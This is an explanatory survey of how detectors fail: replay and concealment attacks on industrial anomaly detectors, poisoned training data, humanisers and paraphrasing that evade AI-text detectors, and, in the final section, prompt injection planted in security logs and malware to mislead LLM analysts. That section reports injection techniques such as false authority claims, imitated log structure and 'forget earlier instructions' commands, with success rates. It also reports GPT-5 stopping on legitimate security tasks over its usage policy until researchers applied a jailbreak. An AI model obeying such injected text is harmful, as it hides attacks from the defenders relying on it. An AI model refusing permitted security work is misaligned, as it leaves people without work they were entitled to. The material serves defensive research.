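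Later work has reached similar conclusions. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proves that in systems where errors accumulate, such as a tank, the damage can grow without limit relative to the signal the detector receives. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) accepts that some attacks will evade any version of its detector, and evaluates the design by the deviation they can cause.

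### Replayed and disguised readings

Many plants have too many sensors for engineers to write an equation for each, so researchers train neural networks to forecast the readings. One common type, the autoencoder, learns to reproduce normal readings. It reproduces unfamiliar combinations badly, and the difference between its input and output serves as the residual.

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) tried to hide sabotage from such a detector. They used data from a simulated water network with 43 sensors and a real test plant with 82. The simplest attack replayed readings from an earlier, normal day. A white-box attack repeatedly changed whichever reading had the largest residual. A black-box attacker recorded normal readings, trained an autoencoder on them, and used it to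 make the sabotaged plant's readings look normal. The table shows the detector's recall.

| Attack | Simulated network | Test plant |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| Replay, all sensors | 0% | 7% |
| White-box, all sensors | 14% | 7% |
| Black-box, all sensors | 14% | 31% |
| Replay, one controller's sensors | 36% | 64% |
| White-box, one controller's sensors | 34% | 12% |
| Black-box, one controller's sensors | 34% | 36% |

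Replay needs no knowledge of the detector and works best when the attacker controls every sensor. With only some of them, replay can make the attack easier to detect, because yesterday's water level may not match what today's pumps are doing. On the simulated network, replaying fewer than 40 of the 43 sensors tended to raise the detector's recall above 60%. But replaying the sensors of one controller lowered it to 36%, so the choice of sensors evidently matters as well as the number.

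The other attacks adjust the false readings to fit the rest, so they need fewer sensors. Altering the readings of four of the test plant's 82 sensors reduced recall to 12%. Erba and colleagues also tried the white-box and black-box attacks live at the plant, controlling all the readings. The detector caught four of five acts of sabotage without concealment and none with it.

*No Need to Know Physics* (2020) tested four more detectors that learn from data. They could not reliably recognise physically impossible readings unless they checked both how each sensor changes over time and how the sensors relate to one another. One detector resisted made-up readings but failed against an unrestricted replay attack.

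Replay remains a problem for current detectors. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) altered recordings from a simulated chemical plant and a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. He compared 11 detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day with one reading every 30 seconds. The table shows the share of altered readings that the best classical detector and the best neural network flagged. The classical group includes PCA and other statistical methods.

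| Disturbance | Classical, real | Neural, real | Classical, simulated | Neural, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Small changes to control settings | 100% | 12% | 100% | 1% |
| Unstable control loop | 100% | 1% | 100% | 90% |
| Related sensors shifted together | 100% | 2% | 100% | 41% |
| Loss of sensor precision | 100% | 0% | 100% | 79% |
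| Artificial oscillation in flow | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The neural networks performed much better in the simulator than on real data. The classical group had a slight advantage in the comparison because it had four detectors to choose from and the neural group had two, but that can't explain a gap between 100% and 12%. Blakely expects neural networks to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change products, which neither of his plants did.

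The high scores for slow drift don't contradict the tank example, because none of these disturbances adapted to a detector's threshold. The zeros for replay may understate how well the detectors would do against a real attack. Blakely altered recordings of normal operation, so there was no physical fault for the other sensors to pick up, and in a plant that runs steadily, an hour of old readings looks much like an hour of new ones.

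One of his classical detectors measured only how quickly readings changed. On the real plant, it did no better than chance when a sensor's readings shifted by a constant amount. It ranked a sensor frozen at a false value as *less* suspicious than a healthy one, because a healthy sensor's readings always vary slightly with noise. PCA, which compares levels, separated the frozen sensors perfectly.

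### Outdated and contaminated training data

Sensor data also drift. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined five detectors on data from three industrial test systems. They set each detector's threshold for residual size so that only 1% of normal training readings exceeded it. On the test data from the treatment plant in Singapore, 78% to 80% of normal readings exceeded the threshold for four of the five detectors.

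Continually updating a detector's record of what is normal can make detection worse as well as better. Shi and colleagues tested updates in 15 combinations of detector and dataset. All eight combinations in which the old record still fitted did worse after updating. The fifth detector's AUC at the treatment plant fell from 0.89 to 0.52. Only four of the other seven combinations improved. A long attack can also become part of the new record, which is how gradual poisoning works against network detectors.

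Attack data can also get into the training set by accident, for example when somebody exports old plant records without removing the hours of a past break-in. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect on 11 detectors, using only the data from the Singapore treatment plant. They added attack readings, labelled as normal, equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. They chose these readings at random in one version and picked those closest to the average normal reading in another. A third version added random noise to normal readings. The table shows F1 scores (0 to 100) with clean training data and in the worst of the twelve tests.

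| Detector | How it judges a reading | Clean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstructs a sequence of readings | 88 | 44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of nearby training readings | 88 | 22 |
| Angle-based | Angles to nearby training readings | 87 | 20 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstructs one set of readings | 87 | 57 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to nearby training readings | 85 | 20 |
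| One-class SVM | Boundary around normal data | 81 | 75 |
| PCA | Main directions of variation | 81 | 77 |
| Histogram | How common each sensor's value is | 77 | 76 |
| Cluster-based | Distance to groups of readings | 75 | 57 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from a trimmed average | 73 | 60 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate it | 73 | 73 |

Most of the detectors that did best with clean training data did badly when it contained attack readings. With 1% randomly chosen attack readings, the scores of the LSTM autoencoder and the three detectors that rely on nearby readings fell to between 31 and 44. The drop makes sense for those three, because a new attack reading looks normal if the training data already contains a similar one. The attack readings closest to normal did less harm in small amounts, but at 10% they badly affected the same three detectors. Noise had little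 effect at the one strength tested.

The test probably exaggerates the danger for those three detectors. Ozbek and colleagues split most of the data at random, as Alatawi did, so a contaminated detector may have trained on part of the attack it was tested on. A detector contaminated with one attack might still catch a different one.

The results may also make PCA look safer than it is. Its score fell by less than 5 points here, but Rubinstein's team had easily poisoned it with traffic designed to do so. Ozbek and colleagues did not design their readings to exploit any particular detector. They also set all the alarm thresholds using clean, labelled data, which an operator with contaminated records may not have.

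### ROAST and the choice of training examples

In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) asked whose data to use for adversarial training when a detector monitors people instead of machines. In one of their cases, a neural network uses readings from a glucose sensor to predict a diabetic patient's blood sugar, and the prediction helps determine the insulin dose. An attacker who raises the readings could cause an overdose, so an anomaly detector checks them before the network uses them.

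A glucose reading that would be alarming for one patient can be normal for another, so a detector trained on all patients may accept too many readings as normal. ROAST simulates an attack on each patient's data, estimates its impact, and divides the patients into a more vulnerable group and a less vulnerable one. The detector then trains only on the less vulnerable group, using both normal and altered readings. This left 3 of 12 patients for training in the diabetes data, 889 of 13,000 in hospital data for predicting deaths, and 11,299 of about 40,000 in intensive-care data for predicting sepsis.

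Compared with training on everybody's normal readings, this gave an average relative increase in recall of 16.2% against a black-box attack and 3.93% against a white-box one. It also helped the more vulnerable patients, whose data it left out. Their recall rose from 65% to 71% across all the attacks and detectors.

The loss of precision depended on the detector. Under the white-box attack, precision fell from 60% to 39% for a nearest-neighbour detector but did not fall for two others. Choosing which patients to train on also didn't help against every attack. With the projected-gradient method, average recall was 62%, compared with 65% when the detectors trained on normal and altered readings from all patients.

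ROAST's practical usefulness is hard to judge because four of the five detectors were set to treat about half of the training data as anomalous. A detector trained only on normal readings would then flag about half of normal readings. For a glucose sensor that reports every five minutes, that is around 144 false alarms a day, so the recall figures come from detectors with a false alarm rate that no patient would tolerate. The attacker in these tests also did not know that the detector existed, and Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that one who did could probably evade it more often.

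### Physical laws and independent sensors

In the tank example, the flow totals exposed the frozen level because the attacker controlled only one of the three sensors. Physical laws connect the readings, so an attacker who falsifies one has to falsify others to match. Urbina and colleagues found a similar benefit in recordings from a large American water facility, without writing out the physical equations. When they forecast one signal using a second, closely related signal as well, an attacker who controlled only the first could do less damage.

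Tampering with pumps and valves is harder to hide than falsifying readings, because the attacker has to predict how the plant will respond. The controller can also counteract the tampering. In simulations of a power grid, a controller that kept increasing its correction while an error lasted eventually cancelled the effect of a hidden attack on the equipment, although the temporary disturbance could still be large. It gave no such lasting protection against false sensor readings.

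These defences fail when one attacker controls every reading. In the tank example, the attacker could freeze the level reading and also report an inflow of 20 litres a minute, the same as the outflow. The readings would then agree, and the two-hour check would not raise an alarm while the tank kept filling. Urbina and colleagues point out that someone who controls all the sensors and equipment can keep the residual at zero and still drive the plant into any unsafe state. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged nuclear centrifuges by changing their speed, also falsified the reported readings.

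A second sensor therefore helps only if the attacker can't reach it by the same route. Two level sensors connected to one controller are both useless once the attacker takes over that controller. Cryptographic signatures on the readings would prevent tampering in transit, but Erba and colleagues note that many plants contain decades-old devices that don't support them.

A cheaper option is a float switch near the top of the tank, wired directly to the inlet valve and not connected to the network. It can't detect a subtle attack. Blakely tested a simple limit alarm in software, which never gave a false alarm but caught almost nothing until the disturbances were large. That sensitivity is good enough for a float switch, provided it closes the valve before the water reaches the rim.

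## Detectors of AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text must infer who or what wrote a text from the finished words alone. There is usually no second reading to check an essay against, whereas flow meters can expose a false tank level. Teachers use these detectors to check essays, and researchers use them to estimate how much of the scientific literature comes from language models. Pangram, a commercial detector, also works with Gmail and the newsletter platform Substack, according to Ren, Raghavan and Garg's *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026). Many people whose text is checked want to evade detection, and a false alarm can seriously harm those who don't.

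### Predictable words and trained classifiers

One method measures how predictable the words are. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so it can also score a text that somebody else wrote. The usual score is perplexity:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | the words before it) ],

where n is the number of words. If every word had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. After "the cat sat on the", the word "mat" keeps the score low and "judge" raises it. Language models mostly choose likely words, so low perplexity is evidence of AI. The weakness is that people also write predictable sentences, especially in lab reports and cover letters.

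The other method is to train a classifier on human and machine text. Developers collect writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, have language models rewrite it, and train the classifier to tell the two versions apart. A classifier trained this way can use many cues besides predictability, but its verdicts are hard to explain. Pangram works this way, and its founder has called it a black box, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*.

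### Epoch AI's test of three detectors

In 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three detectors, Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero. The first two are trained classifiers, while GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies within a text. The human text was 495 passages of about 500 words, written before ChatGPT's release by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages from a short prompt, and another 297 after reading five passages by an author whose style they had to imitate.

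| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text flagged as AI | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Plain AI text missed | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Style imitations missed | 10.1% | 10.8% | 17.8% |
| Scientific imitations missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The detectors were excellent at identifying plain AI text but missed an average of 13% of the imitations. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini. Epoch counted a verdict of "Mixed" as a miss. If Epoch had counted "Mixed" as a detection, Pangram would have missed 6.1% of imitations and GPTZero 8.8%.

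Zero false alarms in 495 passages is a very good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than that, because each author supplied five passages and passages by the same author are not fully independent. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms were on fiction, so a detector's overall rate may be a poor guide to its rate on one kind of writing.

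The imitation test was also fairly easy for the detectors, because the models were given five samples and no feedback on whether their imitations had worked.

### Rewriting tools

Companies sell "humanisers", which rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested one, StealthGPT, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They started with 1,992 human passages, from restaurant reviews to novels, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. After StealthGPT rewrote the AI passages, GPTZero missed around half or more of them in most genres. Originality.ai missed about 5% of the longer passages and up to 21% of the shorter ones. Pangram still caught nearly all the long passages and most of the short ones.

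*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, August 2026) found the opposite for Pangram with another humaniser, Undetectable AI. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each of 642 academic abstracts or write a new one from the article. Pangram missed 13% to 19% of the results. After Undetectable AI had rewritten them, Pangram missed about 97% to 98% and GPTZero missed 96%. The texts also differed, so the choice of humaniser may not explain the whole contrast, but a detector that resists one humaniser may not resist another. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their meaning, and a rewrite that lost it would be of little use to a student.

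A journalist found another gap in Pangram, which tended to pass AI text that rhymed or repeated itself. Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* reports that Pangram labelled 86% of 588 such samples as human. The samples were chosen to exploit this weakness, so the figure doesn't measure how often Pangram misses more typical AI text, such as term papers.

To make AI-written text easier to detect, a company can watermark it by making its model slightly favour certain words according to a secret rule. A detector then counts those words. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, had a second model rewrite watermarked passages several times, which cut the detector's recall from 99.3% to 9.7% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Human readers judged that 70% of the rewritten passages preserved the content well. Someone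 who works out the secret rule can also write text that the detector wrongly attributes to the company's model.

### When the author only wanted an edit

Karr's team also had Gemini improve the prose of human-written abstracts without showing it the rest of the paper. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. A scientist who has a model polish her own abstract is therefore much more likely to be flagged than one who has a model write it and then uses an effective humaniser.

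Whether these were errors is debatable. The prompt asked for at least some changes and for prose that sounded more human, so the edits probably went well beyond fixing commas, and AI had chosen some of the words. Whether that counts as cheating depends on the rules of the university or journal, which a detector's score doesn't reflect.

The results for unedited abstracts are harder to interpret. Neither detector flagged any from 2013–15, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023–25 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Many researchers may have used AI to write the recent abstracts, or human writing may have changed. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of recent chemistry abstracts, and nobody knows how much of that gap comes from differences in AI use.

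### A cap on false positives

A score of 0.8 from one company's detector may mean something quite different from 0.8 from another's. Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest that an institution decide what false-positive rate it will tolerate, then set each detector's threshold to meet that cap and compare how much AI text each one misses. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) does this with 30,925 abstracts that the detectors had not trained on. It sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the abstracts' scores, so that about 309 are flagged.

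Jabarian and Imas concluded that Pangram was the only detector that could meet a 0.5% cap on false positives without losing accuracy. At a threshold of 0.1, it had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and missed at most 1.4% of any language model's text. Originality.ai also met the cap at that threshold, with a rate of 0.3%, but it missed between 2% and 30% of the text, depending on which model wrote it. GPTZero's false-positive rate stayed at 0.7% as the threshold moved from 0.1 to 0.9, because it scored almost every human passage near one end of the scale.

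They also tried capping the false alarm rate at 0.01%, and Originality.ai and GPTZero did much worse than at 1%. But their sample of 1,992 human passages was too small to test that cap, because a single false alarm would be a rate of about 0.05%.

A cap on the false-positive rate holds only for text similar to the text used to set it. Originality.ai's false-positive rate was 0.1% in Jabarian and Imas's sample, at a threshold of 0.5, and 3.8% in Epoch's, at its default setting. GPTZero's was 0.7% in the first sample and zero in the second. The detector versions and the writing differed between the two tests, as they would for a university that relies on somebody else's figures. Even if the cap holds, a university that checks 20,000 honest essays a year at a false-positive rate of 0.5% will flag about 100 of them.

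### Learning from unlabelled text

Text detectors suffer from drift because new language models keep appearing and people's writing changes. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Pangram flagged only 34% of the abstracts that Ren and colleagues generated with it, whereas Pangram reported 99.5% in its own test. The rate rose significantly after an update in May, but a detector that needs labelled examples of a new model's text will always lag behind that model's release.

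Ren and colleagues instead let the detector retrain on the unlabelled text that people submit. It also has a collection of text known to be human. In its ideal form, the method looks for the classifier that minimises

the share of submitted texts classified as human,

while still classifying all the known human texts as human. Submitted texts that resemble the known human ones stay on the human side, and the rest move to the AI side. This works if texts from the same model or humaniser resemble one another, which is hard to see in one essay but easier in a few thousand.

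In the test, an AI agent wrote instructions for rewriting AI text, ran the results through a detector, and revised the instructions until the detector no longer flagged the text. Pangram's detection rate fell from 96% on ordinary AI text to 27.0% on the rewritten text, while the adaptive method detected 93.3% of it.

These two figures both measure recall, although an article by Zewe for MIT News calls the second accuracy. They are still not directly comparable. Pangram judged whole abstracts, while the adaptive method mostly judged single sentences, which should be harder. But the adaptive method, unlike Pangram, had seen unlabelled text from the same attack.

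The false-positive rates probably also differed greatly. Pangram had 27% recall on AI text and a balanced accuracy (the average of its recall on AI text and on human text) of 63.5%, so it flagged practically no human abstracts. In the last round of the experiment, the adaptive method had 99% recall on AI text and a balanced accuracy of 94.4%, so it must have flagged about 10% of human sentences.

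The team's own ordinary classifier is a fairer comparison, because it had the same design as the adaptive method and also judged sentences. In that last round, it caught 49% of the disguised text and the adaptive method caught 99%, both with a false-positive rate of about 10%. Adaptation therefore seems to help a lot, but not enough to make it safe to act on a verdict about one sentence.

The method can also track changes in human writing if it is reversed, with known AI text as the fixed reference. Ren and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on human text from 2010. It recognised 86% of human sentences from that year, but only 73% of those from 2020. The adaptive version kept recognising about 90%, but was worse at detecting AI text.

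Anyone who submits text contributes to the training data, so an attacker could in principle poison the adaptation. The first version learns to class unfamiliar text as AI-written, so an attacker could submit many texts in an unusual human style, perhaps that of a rival, until the detector treats the style as AI. The reversed version counts text that doesn't resemble known AI text as human, so an attacker could submit large amounts of disguised AI text and train the detector to accept more of it. Ren's team drew the unlabelled text from the same mix that they tested on, so their results don't show how much planted text an attack would need. Limiting how much any one user contributes would help, as it does for network detectors.

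### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also derived a limit that no detector can beat, however clever its design:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the sepsis studies. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text are. Take any yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it contains the word "moreover", and compare how often the answer is yes for AI text and for human text. TV is the largest difference that any such question can produce. In symbols,

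TV = ½ · Σ |P_AI(x) − P_human(x)|,

where the sum covers every possible text x. TV is 0 if both sources are equally likely to produce each text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

"Does the detector flag it?" is also a yes-or-no question, so recall can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. The limit on AUROC comes from applying this at every false-positive rate. If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is

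0.5 + 0.2 − 0.04/2 = 0.68.

At the same total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text, a detector with its false-positive rate capped at 1% can catch at most 21% of the AI text. Catching 90% would require a TV of at least 0.89.

The limit is proven, but it matters in practice only if TV is small, and nobody can measure TV directly for real writing. Test results give a rough minimum, because TV is at least recall minus the false-positive rate. Pangram caught all of Epoch's plain AI text and about 90% of the imitations with no false alarms, which suggests a TV close to 1 for the plain text and around 0.9 or more for the imitations. So current detectors mostly miss disguised text because it differs from their training data, not because they have reached the theoretical limit.

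Sadasivan and colleagues expect the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text to shrink as language models improve. They found that text from larger versions of GPT-2 was closer to human text than text from smaller ones, at least when they reduced the vocabulary to five groups of words to make the calculation feasible. GPT-2 is very old, and companies now train their models to answer in a particular style, which could increase TV. But someone who wants to evade detection can train a model to write like a particular person. Ren's team cites an earlier study in which Pangram detected only 3% of such text.

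### More text, more evidence

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit is too pessimistic when a detector can examine several texts from the same source. For n independent texts, the distance becomes

TVₙ = 1 − exp(−n·I + smaller terms),

where I is a positive number that depends on how much the two kinds of text differ. TVₙ approaches 1 as n grows, so detection eventually becomes reliable unless the two kinds are exactly alike.

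Suppose that 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts have some feature, and nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance (TV) between AI and human posts is then 0.2, and a detector that judges a single post by this feature is right 60% of the time. With 25 posts from the same account, a majority vote of the individual judgements is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 posts about 98%.

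This argument works well for detecting automated accounts on social media, which was Chakraborty's example, but much less well for a single essay. Although a longer essay contains more evidence, its sentences aren't independent, and the student may have written half of them. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that the two results don't contradict each other. Extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, but how much it helps depends on how human and AI writing differ.

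### False accusations

Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York, got zero for an essay on Christian and Islamic civilisations after the detector Turnitin rated it 100% AI. He said he had spent hours writing it. His family paid more than $100,000 to sue the university, and in January 2026 a judge ruled in his favour, according to Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*. A student at the University of Houston-Downtown who received an F also won an appeal, as Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*.

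A detector's figure of 98% or 100% may be only a model's score or the share of sentences that look AI-written, though it is easy to misread as the probability that a student cheated. The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on the base rate of AI-written essays. In Schnell's example, 95% of a detector's alarms are correct if half of all essays are AI-written, but only 16% are correct if 1% of essays are.

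The best-known evidence of unfairness comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had especially low perplexity.

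The two groups could have differed in other ways, so the team also had ChatGPT reword the essays. When it made the TOEFL essays' vocabulary sound more native, the average rate at which detectors flagged them as AI-written fell to 12%. When it simplified the American essays' wording, their rate rose to 57%. This is strong evidence that the detectors were reacting to plain vocabulary.

The samples were small and most of those detectors relied on GPT-2, so the 61% is not a fair estimate for current products. But some of the old methods are still available. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 public detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had sent to an editing company, where one of the three researchers works. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, four simple detectors based on word probabilities flagged almost everything. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities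 from two language models, flagged almost nothing, so using probabilities is not always a problem. A detector that flags every text may have an unsuitable threshold.

Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a version that a native speaker had edited. Editing lowered one trained classifier's false-positive rate from 17% to 8%, but raised the rate for Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on probabilities, from 25% to 32%. Human editing can therefore make a false alarm more or less likely, depending on which detector the journal uses.

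The leading commercial detectors now raise far fewer false alarms. Besides the results from Epoch and Karr, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on university applications from before ChatGPT. Other detectors are still very inaccurate. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a test on ten old articles in which Pangram made no mistakes and a tool called Sidekicker flagged all ten as mostly AI.

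The evidence that detectors are no longer biased against non-native writers is weaker. Epoch chose well-known authors, and Karr's team did not report results for multilingual writers separately. Schnell describes one encouraging study in which detectors built specifically for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, were almost perfect and showed no bias against non-native writers. The study shows that a detector can avoid the bias, but not that the detectors teachers find online avoid it.

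Some universities, including Yale, Vanderbilt and Johns Hopkins, don't let teachers use detector results as evidence, according to Dagens PS. Such rules don't prevent accusations based on style. CBS News' *University of Michigan student accused of using AI suing school* describes a lawsuit in which a student says an instructor accused her because of how she wrote and because her papers resembled AI text generated from her own outlines. She says her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder explain her formal, meticulous style. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories and asking the author to explain the work. A student can fake this evidence too, but that takes more effort than running an essay through a humaniser.

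## Language models that read logs and suspicious files

A trained classifier doesn't follow instructions, so a student can't get an AI-written essay past a detector by adding a line that asks for a pass. People can use general-purpose language models for many jobs because these models do follow instructions, and security teams now have them read records and files that intruders have partly written.

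These teams get far more alerts than they can investigate. A language model can label each alert as real or false, summarise an incident, recommend next steps, or explain what a suspicious file would do. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives two commercial examples: VirusTotal's Code Insight, which describes code in plain language, and Microsoft's Copilot in Defender, which helps staff identify malicious files. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes analysts who connect a model to their analysis tools and sometimes let it run commands on a computer. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* cites a survey in which 55% of organisations used AI to detect threats in 2026, up from 46% a year earlier, though those figures probably include older kinds of machine learning.

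### Results when nobody misleads the model

In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 25 investigations from websites that train security staff. Each investigation came with several questions, 229 in all, such as which machine had scanned the network and what the intruder had downloaded. The models could run analysis tools to find the answers.

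Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, correctly answering 82% of the questions in an average investigation, but it got every answer right in only 8 of the 25 investigations. GPT-5 answered 81% correctly and fully solved 5. Later questions often depended on earlier ones, so one mistake could lead to several wrong answers. Some weaker models also oversimplified. When asked which machine was scanning the network, they picked the one that had sent the most packets, while stronger models looked for the pattern of connections that a scan produces.

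Sorting alerts was easier. The team gave four of the models 135 network alerts, of which 55 were real.

| Model | Real alerts recognised | False alarms recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 of 55 | 80 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 of 55 | 73 of 80 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51 of 55 | 68 of 80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 of 55 | 46 of 80 |

GPT-5's record on false alarms is excellent, but 80 cases are too few to rule out a true rate of nearly 4%. The two leading models are more than a year old, so current ones probably do better.

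The scores don't reflect that GPT-5 also stopped on some tasks with errors about its usage policy. The team got it to finish every task only by using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. A model that refuses to discuss attacks is poorly suited to security analysis, and at least one group of hackers has tried to provoke such a refusal.

### Evidence that the intruder wrote

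A log is a record that software keeps of events. When somebody visits a website, the server typically records the address they asked for, the name of their browser, and any username they tried. The visitor's computer supplies all of this, so an attacker can put almost any text into the log without breaking into anything. Someone who writes a malicious script has even more freedom, because they can add comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the script.

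An ordinary database stores such text harmlessly, but a language model receives its instructions and the log as one run of text, with no dependable boundary between them. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material that the model reads, hoping the model will take it as an instruction.

Good words helped a spam message by outweighing the suspicious ones in the filter's total score. Injected text can change what a language model does with the evidence of an attack while leaving all of that evidence visible.

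### A test on security logs

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often this works on logs. Their intruder can send traffic to a company's public servers but has no password and no access to the internal network. He knows that a language model will probably read the logs, but not what instructions it has. He adds one of four kinds of text to the record of his attack:

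- A direct command orders the model to ignore its instructions.
- A false claim of authority pretends that somebody in charge has already cleared the event.
- Imitated structure copies the layout of the log, so that the record seems to end early and a reassuring verdict seems to follow.
- A disguised command looks like encoded or machine-generated text.

Pandey and Bhujang asked GPT-4o-mini to label each log, summarise it or recommend a response, and tried every attack on every task under four set-ups. The first had no defence. The second put tags around each field and told the model the contents were untrusted data. The third added a filter that removed suspicious phrases, and the fourth used tags and restricted the model to a few fixed answers. Each of the 48 combinations used 200 artificial logs, 120 of them malicious.

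The table shows how often the two most effective attacks succeeded.

| Task | Attack | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
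| Recommend | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Disguised commands never worked. Direct commands never changed a label and succeeded at most 15% of the time on the other tasks. GPT-4o-mini never labelled a malicious log harmless when the added text was a crude command, so the 68% must come from the false claims of authority rather than ordinary mistakes.

Averaged over all attacks and tasks, the success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with tags and fixed answers. But that average includes attacks that hardly ever work, and an intruder has no reason to use those. If he picks the best attack for each task, he succeeds 68% of the time on average against the undefended model, 30% against fixed answers and 26% against the filter. The defence with the best average is therefore no better than the filter against an intruder who chooses well. (The gap between 30% and 26% is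 too small to mean much, and Pandey and Bhujang didn't test the filter and fixed answers together.)

The 33% in the first row is odd, because limiting the model to fixed answers as well as using tags more than doubled the success rate of false-authority attacks. Pandey and Bhujang note that a limit on the answer takes effect only after the model has read the false claim. That explains why the limit might not help, but not why it would make the attacks more successful, and with 120 malicious logs the gap is too large to be chance.

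All these figures come from one small 2024 model, which also classified 34 of 80 false alarms as real attacks in Jajodia's test. They may be a poor guide to current models. Real logs also contain cut-off and reformatted fields, which could help or hinder an attack. Pandey and Bhujang included 80 harmless logs in each test but give no false-positive rates for them, so a defence could look good partly because it made the model more likely to flag any log.

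Their own simulation shows how quickly such findings go out of date. It was a simple program that imitated a language model's mistakes, based on earlier research. It predicted that direct commands would change an undefended model's label 92% of the time, but the true figure was zero.

### Why summaries were the most exposed

An intruder who wants to corrupt a label has to make the model give one specific wrong answer. Injected text can change many more things in a summary, including which events it mentions, how serious it makes them sound and whether it calls for action.

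With no defence, imitated structure corrupted 96% of the summaries, but the study counted no explicit "benign" labels among them. Most left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. Software that checks the output for false labels would miss these summaries. An analyst would have to go back to the log to notice the problem, as with the accidental omissions in summaries of patient data.

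However, the count of zero looks too strict. An example summary in the paper describes traffic as routine and "classified as benign", although the traffic included an obvious attack. A simple search would catch that summary, but not one that just leaves out the attack.

The difference between 96% and 68% also comes partly from the scoring. A summary counted as corrupted if it omitted the attack or accepted the injected text, while a label counted as corrupted only if it was "benign". But the broader definition for summaries can't explain most of the 96%, because under it direct commands corrupted 7% of undefended summaries and disguised commands corrupted none. GPT-4o-mini could evidently summarise these logs well enough when the injected text didn't imitate their structure.

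### Attempts in real malware

The first documented attempt to mislead an AI analyst from inside a malicious file failed. In June 2025 somebody in the Netherlands uploaded unfinished malware to VirusTotal that contained a command to forget all earlier instructions and report that the file was clean. Check Point Research tested it on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis. This fits the log study, where crude commands also worked poorly.

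SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac backdoor that contains 38 fake system messages. The company links the backdoor to North Korea. The messages imitate the format an analysis tool might use to pass information to its model, and they report problems such as a full disk or an expired login, apparently to make the model give up. This real attack uses imitated structure, as in the log study, but SentinelLABS gives no success rate.

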